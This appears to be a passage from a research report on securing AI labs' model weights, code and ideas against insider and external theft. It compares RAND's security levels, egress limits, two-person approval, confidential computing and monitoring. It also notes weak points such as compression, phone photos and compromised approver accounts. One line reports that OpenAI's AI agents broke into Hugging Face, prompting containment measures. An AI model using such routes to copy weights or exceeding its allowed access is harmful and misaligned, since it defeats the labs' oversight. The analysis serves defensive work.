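The 2024 study of model weights did publish its scores. The table shows a selection, using RAND's attacker classes, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5).

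| Technique for reaching weights | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Misconfigured systems | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Outside code built into the company's software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
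| Placing a candidate on the staff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In that study, a score of 1 meant up to a 20% chance of success, 2 meant 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which meant more than 80%. RAND assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A criminal gang's score of 4 for bribery therefore means a 60–80% chance that bribing someone at such a company would bring the gang closer to the weights, not a 60–80% chance of stealing a leading lab's weights. The score also doesn't measure how often anyone tries.

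The two studies seem to disagree about attacks through outside software. The 2024 study gave this route a score of 1 for amateurs, but in 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported high scores for every class of attacker. The difference could arise because the studies covered different secrets, because the scoring method changed, or because the threat itself changed. People outside RAND can't tell which without the 2026 scores.

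### Comparing the routes

The ratings in the next table are rough judgements based on these opinions, the company data and the known cases. Frequency means how often a secret leaves the lab's control by that route. This happens much more often than a competitor gains from the secret.

| Route | Secrets mainly at risk | Frequency | Harm per event | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and files given to outside chatbots | Ideas, code, safety findings | High | Usually low | Strong on uploads at ordinary companies; none on harm at labs |
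| Outside coding assistants | Code, credentials | High where labs allow them | Usually low; high if the vendor copies a whole repository | Strong on how it happens; weak on harm |
| Conversation and leavers' memories | Ideas, safety findings | Probably high | Low to very high | Weak, because few records exist |
| Exposed credentials | Credentials, then whatever they open | Fairly high | Usually low; extreme if they open stored weights | Good for AI start-ups; weak for leading labs |
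| Accidental publication | Code, documents | Occasional | Medium | Strong; Anthropic confirmed its cases |
| Contractors and suppliers | Training data, project details, use of models; sometimes weights | Occasional | Medium to high | Good on breaches; weak on what labs lost |
| Deliberate copying by staff | Code, documents; possibly weights | Rare | High | One theft conviction, under appeal, and two unproven accusations |
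| Staff recruited, coerced or placed by a state | Anything they can reach, including weights | Unknown, probably rare | Very high | Weak; mostly expert opinion |

Common leak routes mostly threaten code and ideas, because these are small and many people need them for everyday work. Two pages of notes on a training method contain about 5,000 characters and fit in one paste. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, and pasting it into a chatbot 100,000 characters at a time would take 10 million pastes. A leaked idea is also useful even if the listener remembers only the main point, whereas a small fragment of the weights is useless on its own.

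Weights also exist in fewer places than research ideas, which researchers have to discuss, write down and turn into code. A lab can keep weights on central servers and let most staff use the model without being able to copy the file. Stealing weights therefore usually takes privileged access or several steps, and the thief has to move a very large file without anyone stopping the transfer. Fewer people can do this than can leak an idea, and even fewer would do it by accident.

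Exposed credentials connect the two groups, because a credential is a short piece of text that can give access to stored weights. Harmonic Security detected 5,903 credentials in its data, about one for every 3,800 uploads. At that rate, staff in the middle case would send about 24 credentials a year to unapproved accounts, though most of those credentials would not give access to anything important. A lab might send more, because coding assistants accounted for 0.4% of the AI use that Harmonic recorded but 5.7% of the exposed access keys.

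Frequency alone is therefore a poor guide to where a lab should spend its effort. Suppose the chance of a lab's weights being stolen is 1 in 1,000 per year. The middle estimate for harmful leaks through unapproved accounts is 0.09 a year, which is 90 times higher. Weight theft would still be the larger risk if it did more than 90 times as much damage as a typical leak.

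## Controls on the weights themselves

RAND's main measures for protecting weights rely on the file's large size and on most staff being able to use a model without reading the file. Most of these measures start at level 3 because level 2 doesn't cover insiders, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

### Keeping weights on a few monitored servers

A lab at level 2 keeps its weights on servers and off laptops, but researchers may still copy them between servers without any central record. At level 3, the lab stores them in a few centrally managed places, such as one for training, one for research and one for serving customers, and staff can't freely make more copies. The machines that hold the weights or their decryption keys don't run any software that is less secure, and the lab doesn't share those machines with other companies.

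Keeping the weights only on central servers mainly protects against careless and departing insiders. An engineer who never had the weights on a laptop can't lose them with the laptop or still have them there after changing jobs. Central storage also makes the other controls possible, since a security team can only log and restrict access to copies it knows about. It protects much less against an administrator who runs the central servers.

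The technology is ordinary. The main drawback is inconvenience, because researchers have to use the managed copy instead of putting one on whichever machine is free. Some labs had not fully switched by May 2025, when Thiergart (2025) said in *Security* that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights, though she expected the practice to decline. Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group working out how labs could reach level 5.

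RAND also suggests planting a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought such decoys were ineffective. Decoys seem least useful against an insider who already knows where the real weights are.

### Reducing the number of people with access

At level 3, RAND caps how many people may have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits what comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These permissions expire unless renewed. People without them can still use the finished model.

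The chance that at least one person is malicious rises with the number of people, as in the calculation for the companies with access to Claude Mythos. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, the chance of at least one among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured the actual rate at AI labs.

| People with access | Chance of at least one malicious person | Chance of at least two |
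|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 makes it about 13 times less likely that the group includes a malicious person. A smaller group also helps against hackers who steal an employee's login, because fewer logins give access to the weights.

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights doesn't stop a malicious person who keeps that access, and it makes the remaining people more obvious targets for an intelligence service to bribe or threaten. At level 5, RAND adds security guards and counterintelligence support for staff who handle sensitive material.

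RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the burden. The burden depends on how many researchers need to work on the weights directly, and better interfaces can reduce that number.

Vetting could lower the assumed 0.1%. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access, but a company can't investigate its staff as a government can. Thiergart argued that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry, which also relies heavily on technical staff who aren't US citizens. Her task force has since published a first draft of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft leaves open whether private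 vetting can ever be good enough without government help.

### Requiring a second person's approval

Multi-party authorisation forces a malicious employee to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. At RAND's level 3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve each full copy of the weights.

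If a theft needs two malicious people, the chance that a group of 50 contains at least two is about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of the chance that it contains at least one. The rule may also protect an employee under threat, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that they can't copy the weights alone.

The 0.12% figure is too low because it assumes that each person's chance of being malicious is independent of everyone else's. Someone who wants to steal the weights can try to recruit a friend. An intelligence service that already controls one employee can ask that person which colleagues are in debt or having doubts. Members of one team may also share a grievance. If a malicious insider had a 10% chance of recruiting a second person, recruitment alone would put the chance of a malicious pair at 4.9% × 10%, or about 0.5%, which is about four times the original figure.

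An honest approver can also make a mistake. A request to copy the weights to a new data centre may look the same whether or not the requester is loyal, and the approver sees only the stated reason. An approver who handles dozens of requests a week may stop reading them closely, and a junior engineer may hesitate to question a senior researcher.

An attacker who controls two employees' computers could use one account to propose a change and the other to approve it overnight, without deceiving anyone. At level 4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect, so that other people have time to object. Thiergart and colleagues include the standard advice to rotate approvers, so that a thief can't count on a particular colleague being on duty. They also require one approver to come from the most thoroughly vetted group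 of staff.

Two-person approval is an established practice in other industries, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Preventing people from bypassing it is harder than adopting it. RAND warns that the rule fails if the software has an override button or if staff can reach the same files without the normal tools.

### Interfaces that keep the weights out of reach

Some researchers need to do more with a model than send it questions, for example to train it further. At level 3, RAND recommends giving even these researchers three kinds of interface rather than letting them read the weights file freely.

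| Interface | What staff can do | What keeps the weights in | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved functions | Run or train the model through a fixed set of commands | The security team has certified that the commands are hard to abuse | Little flexibility |
| Capped output | Run any code on a secure server | Only a small amount of data can leave, such as 400 kilobytes an hour | Researchers can use up their allowance |
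| Isolated network | Work freely with the weights | The computers have no outside connections, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving | Expensive and hard to expand |

These interfaces restrict malicious researchers who have a good work reason to use the weights, and who would therefore keep their access under a cap on the number of people allowed it. They restrict the engineers who maintain them less, so RAND applies multi-party authorisation to the interface code.

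Certifying a command takes care. Even if a command returns only a single number from the file, someone could repeat it until they had the whole file.

An isolated network works only because people can't carry much data out in their heads or on paper, so it protects weights far better than it protects training methods.

All three interfaces would disrupt existing research. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) breaks its rules, because it gives full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose stricter rules, which ban interactive coding in the areas that hold the weights and require staff to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there. A researcher who now changes a line, looks at the result and changes another would have to put each version through that process. Experiments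 that don't need direct access to the weights could run elsewhere on the lab's isolated network with fewer restrictions.

Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to persuade leading engineers to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft standard would let them work from secure offices in places such as San Francisco, connected by encrypted links. Those offices would need the same physical protection as the data centre, including windowless, shielded rooms and double-doored entrances that control access.

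### Limits on outgoing traffic

An egress limit restricts how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The time a transfer takes is:

time = size / bandwidth

The table compares a trillion-parameter model of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, with a 5-kilobyte note describing a training method.

| Speed of the connection | 1 TB of weights | 5 KB note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.00004 seconds |
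| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.04 seconds |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 3 seconds |

The slowest speed matches RAND's suggestion for level 4, which caps the data leaving in a year at about 5% of the size of the weights. For this model that is 50 gigabytes a year, which is slower than a 1990s dial-up modem but would still barely delay the note. The lab enforces the cap in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise it.

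Slowing the transfer gives the lab more time to notice the theft. xAI says it discovered an engineer's alleged copying after 17 days. In that time, a thief could move about 18% of a one-terabyte file at 1 megabit per second. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief could move the whole file on the first day. Google took 19 months to find Linwei Ding's first uploads, which is long enough to move the whole file at 1 megabit per second, but only about 8% of it under RAND's cap.

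Compression weakens such limits, so RAND advises labs to set them as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. A lab must also limit the total for all staff as well as the amount per person. In RAND's example, 50 researchers may each move 1 gigabyte a month. One of them would need 83 years to move a terabyte, but all 50 together would need only 20 months.

RAND's level 5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 12 times the level 4 cap. Level 5 also requires several reviewers to approve every transfer, which protects the weights more than the cap does.

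Egress limits help against malicious insiders with legitimate access because they apply regardless of a person's permissions and even if nobody has noticed a theft. They don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, and a memory card can hold a terabyte. RAND therefore recommends that labs ban phones, laptops and USB sticks near the servers at level 4 and remove or block unused ports.

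In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya estimates that devices to record traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. These devices only record traffic, so a lab would need other hardware to slow it.

A limit on outgoing data is far more disruptive when it restricts legitimate work. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that companies serving models often move hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres each day. A service sending out 100 gigabytes a day would use up a yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes in 12 hours. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a server's outputs as well as limiting their volume.

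Thiergart and colleagues propose confining each protected store of weights to one building and having staff carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. They accept that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. To save bandwidth, they suggest processing results before sending them out, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its answer.

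These drawbacks help explain why RAND's experts argued over egress limits more heatedly than over most measures. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Egress limits had little history of use on weights. They also depend on models staying large, and RAND warns that they may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

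### Encrypting weights while the model is running

Labs can encrypt weights in storage and during transfer, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, an administrator who controls the machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The process RAND recommends works roughly as follows:

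1. The lab audits the program that will run the model and signs it cryptographically.
2. The chip checks the signature and refuses to run anything else in the protected area.
3. The program decrypts the weights there, using a key that never leaves the area.
4. The program runs the model and releases only its answer.

The chip can also send a signed record of its identity and software to another computer. This lets the lab confirm that the chip is genuine and correctly configured before sending it any weights.

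The method is meant to guard against people who run the machines but don't need to see the weights, such as system administrators and a cloud company's staff. It doesn't stop someone who can get a malicious program approved and signed, so it depends on honest and careful reviewers. It also offers little protection against a researcher whose work requires reading the weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, but the technology for AI chips was not ready for commercial use. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that makers of commercial systems did not promise their systems would withstand physical attacks. A malicious technician with access to the machines might therefore still get past these protections. Existing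 systems also could not prevent someone from combining several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

Labs can't fix these gaps quickly by themselves, because chip makers need years to add security features to new designs. Common standards are also at an early stage. NIST held a workshop in July 2026 with talks on trusted execution environments, a RAND standard for level 3 and the draft for level 5 (NIST, 2026). NIST's own recommendations for AI data centres were still an initial public draft in August, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

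### What Anthropic and OpenAI have described

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the most detailed account of such controls among the sources here. It describes measures the company introduced in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access expires automatically.

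Anthropic also introduced egress limits, which it called "preliminary". It expected to lower them over time until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Setting them up had already required the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect unusual transfers. In its announcement, Anthropic said that two-party authorisation followed other companies' practice, whereas egress limits were more specific to protecting weights.

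These measures were not meant to provide full protection against insiders. Anthropic's standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders or employees working for a state. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have permanent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Two-person approval applies to these people and may well hinder them, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls would stop them.

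Less is known about OpenAI's controls in 2025. That July, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* reported stricter handling of sensitive information and more vetting of staff. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* added that OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet and required fingerprint scans for some office areas. OpenAI also blocked all connections to outside networks unless someone had approved them, a rule that Design & Reuse linked to protecting the weights. These accounts all rely on one *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another.

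Blocking unapproved connections stops an employee from sending the weights to a personal cloud account, but an approved connection could still carry the whole file at full speed. A bandwidth limit slows every connection, including approved ones.

OpenAI announced further changes in 2026, after tests suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption for weights, tighter limits on network access and more monitoring, but does not explain how the new protections work. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

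OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The company used the pause to strengthen the isolation and network controls around its training systems, and held back one large training run until 28 August. These controls were meant to contain the models, but they can also stop theft by staff. The delay gives some idea of how much adding isolation to systems already in use can slow training.

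### Copies and exceptions that undo the controls

One poorly protected copy can expose the weights, however well the other copies are protected. Suppose the main store has a 0.1% chance of theft each year and a forgotten research copy has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.999 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. Halving the risk at the main store would lower the combined chance by less than 0.05 percentage points, while deleting the research copy would lower it to 0.1%.

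Such copies build up through normal work. Labs save versions of a model during training in case a run fails, and researchers make altered versions for experiments. A version saved late in training may be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model, but a lab could easily leave it off its list of protected files. At level 2, RAND recommends that labs regularly search their networks for copies that break the rules, or prevent staff from making them.

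Debugging creates another kind of exception. When a customer-facing service fails, an engineer may need direct access to find the fault, and a manager has good reason to grant it. The exception becomes more dangerous if nobody cancels it afterwards, so automatic expiry, which Anthropic uses, helps. RAND's level 5 rule is much stricter. It forbids staff to break security policy even during an outage, which a company with paying customers would find hard to accept.

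Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". It didn't say how many there were or which controls they affected. That information would help outsiders judge how well the weights are protected, but it could also help an attacker.

Copies at cloud companies are harder for a lab to supervise. At level 3, RAND allows a lab to keep weights in a cloud company's data centre, but only on machines and networks reserved for sensitive data, and no outside service may have access to the weights. RAND doubts that standard cloud services could meet its storage requirements for level 4. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including multi-party review of code, protection against insiders and logs of access. A lab can require these measures by contract, but it depends on audits and the partner's honesty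 to know whether they work.

Partners' staff also count towards the number of people with access. If a lab limits access to 50 of its own people, but two partners each have 50 administrators who could reach the weights, the total is 150. At the assumed rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of them is malicious rises from 4.9% to about 14%. Confidential computing could reduce this risk more directly than the other controls, because it is designed to let a partner run a model without being able to read its weights. Where a partner doesn't use it, the safety of the weights depends on the partner's own systems. Intruders broke into Fireworks AI in October 2026, and the breach affected some customers' incomplete models. Egress limits on those customers' own networks could not have helped.

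## Controls on code, documents and ideas

Limits on outgoing traffic can delay the theft of model weights for years, but they barely slow the theft of a short note on a training method. Researchers also have to read such notes to do their jobs. A lab therefore has to protect code, documents and ideas mainly by limiting who learns each secret and watching what those people do with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out measures for this in their insight security levels (ISLs), each of which includes the levels below it.

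| Level | Main measures for code, documents and ideas | Rules that affect AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Confidentiality agreements that cover insights; software that detects intrusions | Test versions of the lab's own models stay off the public internet |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices; access by job role; sharing only with teams that need the information; security training; exit procedures | Approved browser extensions only; review before insights become training data |
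| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels; formal compartments; DLP; limits on clipboards and screen capture; UEBA; screening of new staff; no personal devices or USB drives for this work | Approved outside websites only, on computers that handle insights |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive insights; traceable copies; searches of people leaving secure areas; rules on travel and relationships | No coding assistants that send data to outside vendors |
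| ISL5 | Staff confined to one top compartment; no remote work on insights; government-style clearance; possibly housing on site | Nothing further that names AI tools |

RAND intends these as rough benchmarks and advises against using them as a compliance checklist, so a lab can adopt a measure before reaching the level RAND lists it under.

### Labels and compartments

A sensitivity label shows how staff and software should treat a file. A lab might label files "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", depending on how much harm disclosure would do. The operating system reads the label and can block copying of the file to outside cloud storage or stop unapproved programs from opening it.

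Labels work badly when people don't know what to label. A researcher who posts a surprising result in a chat channel may not realise that it needs protection. If managers mark almost everything "highly restricted" to be safe, staff can't tell which secrets matter and may start working around the rules. Labels also don't cover ideas that people mention in meetings, because there is no file to label.

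Compartments limit how much one person or one stolen account can reveal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical lab where one team has a training recipe that saves a lot of compute, and a researcher on another team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

| Level | How she gets an answer | What an intruder with her account could reach |
|---|---|---|
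| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files | The whole recipe, and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | The team's leader gives her a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A cleared colleague writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a logged channel | The same, but requests to several compartments would trigger an alert |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, and software marks her copy | The same; even control of her team's servers would not decrypt the recipe |
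| ISL5 | An administrator passes on her request, and staff carry the answer over on a storage device | Her own compartment, which has no network link to the other team's |

Moving from ISL1 to ISL2 removes most employees' access to the recipe. This requires no new software, only that managers keep checking who needs to know it. ISL3 adds codewords for compartments, separate confidentiality agreements and technical access checks. RAND's overview places formal lists of authorised people at ISL2, but its detailed benchmark starts them at ISL3.

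A summary can still give away a secret. If a training recipe works well only when a tenth of the data is computer code, that one fact may help a competitor more than all the details the summary leaves out. Someone has to judge, for each request, whether a summary reveals too much, and that person may not know what competitors have already worked out.

Compartments also need to cover the lab's own AI assistants, but RAND's benchmarks don't specifically limit an assistant to what its user may read. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance among the field's security needs. One co-author helps run a company that develops tools for overseeing agents.

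### Software that watches files, clipboards and browsers

Data loss prevention (DLP) first appears at ISL3, where it monitors the channels through which data can leave and blocks or quarantines suspicious transfers. As at other companies, it will probably miss an idea that someone has put in their own words.

At ISL4 the operating system also tracks where sensitive data goes, a technique called file tainting. When someone copies or exports a sensitive file, the system tags the new file too, and tagged files can't leave without a logged exemption. Renaming or converting the file doesn't remove the tag. The system can't identify which sentences in a new document came from a secret, so a cautious lab might tag everything a program writes after opening a sensitive file. Within weeks, most of a researcher's documents could carry tags, and the security team would constantly have to grant exemptions.

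Limits on clipboards and screen capture stop staff from pasting an insight into an unmanaged program or saving a screenshot of it. They block careless pastes, but a determined person can get around them. Retyping a 5,000-character note at 200 characters a minute would take 25 minutes, and photographing it with a phone would take a second. ISL3 forbids staff to use personal devices for work on insights, but only ISL4 requires them to leave their phones outside secure research areas.

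Lists of approved browser extensions are cheap, and the browser can enforce them. They address a common problem, as Verizon's data on unauthorised AI extensions show. A single review isn't enough, because a publisher or an attacker can change an extension after approval. Attackers did this to the Claude Code extension that Cursor's users downloaded in October 2026.

DLP systems can also copy the secrets they protect, since an alert may include the text that triggered it. RAND cited companies that handle a client's DLP alerts as an example of vendors whose compromise can expose the client's data.

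### Traceable copies

At ISL4 a lab can give each person a slightly different version of a document. If the text has 12 places where either of two wordings would work, there are 2¹², or 4,096, versions, enough for every member of a 3,000-person lab. If a version leaks, the lab can tell whose copy it was. A related method, the canary trap, plants false details, such as an altered setting in a training recipe.

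Both methods work only if the lab sees the leaked version. If a competitor uses a stolen recipe privately, the lab has nothing to compare. A thief can remove the marks by rewriting the note, and two employees can find them by comparing their copies. Even a clear match shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it, since an intruder could have taken it from an honest person's laptop. False details could also mislead a colleague into running an expensive experiment with the wrong setting.

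Traceable copies may be more useful as a deterrent. An employee who knows each copy is unique has a reason not to forward one to a journalist or friend, but could still describe its contents.

### UEBA and the problem of false alarms

UEBA, which is introduced at ISL3, learns each account's usual hours, files and transfers and raises an alert when they change. It is useful against insiders because it can flag a transfer that the person had permission to make. It is less likely to flag someone who takes only the files they use every day, or who was already copying files when the software learned their usual behavior.

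The larger difficulty is that malicious staff are rare. Suppose that a lab has 3,000 staff, three of them malicious, and that UEBA catches 90% of malicious staff within a year. It also wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each month. In a year:

true alarms = 3 × 0.9 = 2.7

false alarms = 2,997 × 0.01 × 12 ≈ 360

Only about one alarm in 134 would point to a malicious person. If each alarm took two days to investigate, the lab would need more than three full-time investigators. If the false alarms fell at random, about 340 honest people, or 11% of the staff, would come under suspicion at least once a year. Software with a tenth of the error rate would still raise about 13 false alarms for every true one. All these rates are assumptions, but the result would be similar for any lab where few people are malicious.

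Combining signals can help a lot. Suppose the lab checks each UEBA alarm against a second signal, such as DLP records, and this clears 99% of the honest staff and confirms 90% of the malicious ones.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Malicious staff caught, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| UEBA alone | 360 | 2.7 |
| UEBA, then a second check that clears 99% of honest staff | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| UEBA, then a second check that clears only 70% of them | 108 | 2.4 |
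| An alarm from either of two independent systems as good as UEBA | 716 | 3.0 |

The 99% figure is optimistic because innocent events often trigger several signals at once. A researcher who moves to a new project opens unfamiliar files, works late and transfers a lot of data, so UEBA and DLP may both flag the move. The third row is probably closer to what a lab would get. Combining signals helps most when their errors have different causes. No combination will catch someone who photographs a screen or explains a method over dinner if no system records it.

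An experiment on a related problem, detecting unapproved AI agents on a Windows computer, shows why the kind of signal matters. For *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built 12 artificial agents and harmless programs that behaved the same way but connected to services without AI. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless program. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the service a program connects to, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs.

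The detector did worse with an agent that ran intermittently, detecting it in about one scan in three. If hourly scans were independent, the chance of missing such an agent through an eight-hour day would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. Canale and Soulis tested a tool they had built, on one computer, so their study is more useful for understanding how detection can fail than for predicting error rates at a company.

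A resignation is another useful signal. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 staff leave each year, including two of the three malicious people, and the lab searches each leaver's last three months of activity. At the same error rates, this would produce about nine false alarms and 1.8 true ones, so one alarm in six would be real. The search would miss malicious people who stay, and uploads made more than three months before someone leaves, as most of Linwei Ding's were at Google.

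RAND's exit procedures, which start at ISL2, don't include such a search. Under them, the lab closes the departing person's accounts, collects their devices, asks them to confirm that they have returned or deleted the lab's data, and reminds them of their legal duties. Ding's signed but false statement to Google shows why a lab should also check its transfer logs before relying on a signature.

### Where outside AI tools fit in RAND's levels

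Under the ISL2 rule on training data, a lab has to review any use of sensitive insights to train its own models. It also has to keep the resulting model within the same security boundary as the insights, so that a public model doesn't reveal them. The rule doesn't cover a researcher who pastes notes into another company's chatbot. A separate ISL2 rule forbids sending insights through uncontrolled channels such as personal email, which would presumably include a personal chatbot account. At this level, the lab depends largely on staff following the policy.

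ISL3, which is meant to stop insiders, already blocks much of the most common leak route, although the ban on outside coding assistants starts only at ISL4. On computers that handle insights, staff may visit only approved outside websites, and clipboard limits and DLP restrict them further. An engineer on such a machine couldn't easily paste code into an unapproved chatbot.

Three gaps remain. If the lab approves a chatbot's website for its business accounts, staff may also be able to log in with personal accounts, unless the lab controls which accounts work. Staff can still photograph screens with their phones. An approved coding assistant can send the lab's code to its vendor every working day without breaking any ISL3 rule.

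The best defence of RAND's ordering is that it matches each level to an attacker. An ISL3 lab is defending against criminal gangs and its own malicious staff, and sending code to a well-defended vendor under contract doesn't give it to either. It does give gangs a second place to attack. If the lab and the vendor each had a 2% chance of a successful break-in per year, the code's total exposure would roughly double to 4%. Some labs might accept that in return for a much better tool. An ISL4 lab can't, because it is defending against states, which are more capable of breaking into the vendor. Banning such tools at ISL3 could also push engineers towards personal accounts, which would be worse.

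This defence works only if the vendor doesn't compete with the lab. RAND puts industrial espionage in the attacker class that ISL3 is meant to stop, and a rival that supplies the assistant receives the code without stealing it. The contract may forbid any use of the code, but the lab can't check whether the rival complies. A lab at ISL3 therefore has good reason to adopt the ISL4 rule early for rivals' assistants, at least for its most valuable code. The rule also needs to be extended from coding assistants to chatbots and meeting recorders.

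### Bans, business accounts and models inside the lab

A lab has three main policies to choose from, and can use different ones for different kinds of work.

| Policy | Who outside receives the lab's text | Evidence on unapproved use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on outside tools | Nobody, if staff obey | Some staff continue in secret | The lab loses useful tools and can't see the hidden use |
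| Approved business accounts | The provider, under contract | Many staff still use other tools | The provider may be a competitor |
| Models run inside the lab | Nobody | No direct data | A weaker model may send staff elsewhere; one team's secrets may reach another |

Security vendors and consultancies often argue that bans backfire. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by the consultancy DNV, reports that about one in four organisations first responded to generative AI with a ban. It also cites an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought an AI subscription, while staff at more than 90% regularly used personal tools for work. DNV concludes that bans have driven AI use out of sight, but these figures don't compare companies that had bans with companies that didn't.

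They also weaken the case for DNV's remedy, an approved subscription. If 40% of companies had a subscription and at least 90% had staff using personal tools, at least 30% had both. That means at least three-quarters of the companies with a subscription still had staff using personal tools, though the figures don't show how much they used them.

TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports an analyst's survey results that support the same conclusion. The survey found that 79% of organisations officially provided AI services, while 53% of knowledge workers admitted using unapproved ones. Even if everyone at the other 21% of organisations used unapproved tools, about 40% of workers at organisations with approved tools must have done so too. This assumes that both groups of organisations employ the same number of workers on average. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption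 across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports an IBM-sponsored survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI but only 22% relied solely on their employer's tools. Some of the others may have had permission to use their own.

Academic evidence on AI bans is thin but broadly consistent in showing that some employees evade them. In an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), some participants at companies with total bans admitted using AI secretly. Three participants kept it off their work computers and used it on personal laptops, which their employers' monitoring wouldn't cover. One participant who sometimes supervised others had ignored colleagues' use. The participants had an unusually strong reason to break the rules, because AI helped them with tasks that are slow with a screen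 reader, so the study can't show how common secret use is.

Canale and Soulis cite a theoretical model in which prohibition leaves risk nearly unchanged, a result that depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave. They also cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use. Among those who used AI regularly, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. If both percentages refer to the same group, at least 12% used both.

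MIT researcher van der Meulen told MIT Sloan that banning AI tools won't work, and neither will failing to provide any. *Bring Your Own AI*, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, also recommends guidelines that let staff experiment. At Zoetis, an example cited by MIT Sloan, employees can apply for licences to AI tools through an internal store. Quick approvals of this kind give employees one less excuse for using a personal account.

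These studies show that neither a ban nor a new subscription ends unapproved use. They can't show how much either policy reduces it, because none of them measures use at the same company before and after the change. Even if a ban cut secret uploads by 80%, a survey would still find plenty of people making them. A lab could get better evidence by introducing an approved tool to some teams a few months before others and comparing the teams' traffic to outside services.

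Unlike most surveyed companies, leading labs can run a first-rate model on their own machines. This looks like the best default for sensitive research because it keeps text away from outside providers, as long as the model is good enough that staff don't look elsewhere. Business accounts make sense for less sensitive work where an outside tool is clearly better. A ban is most useful as a backstop on the machines that hold the most valuable code, where the lab can enforce it. Without a good replacement for the banned tool, staff may turn to personal accounts, as reportedly happened at xAI.

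### Costs to research, privacy and trust

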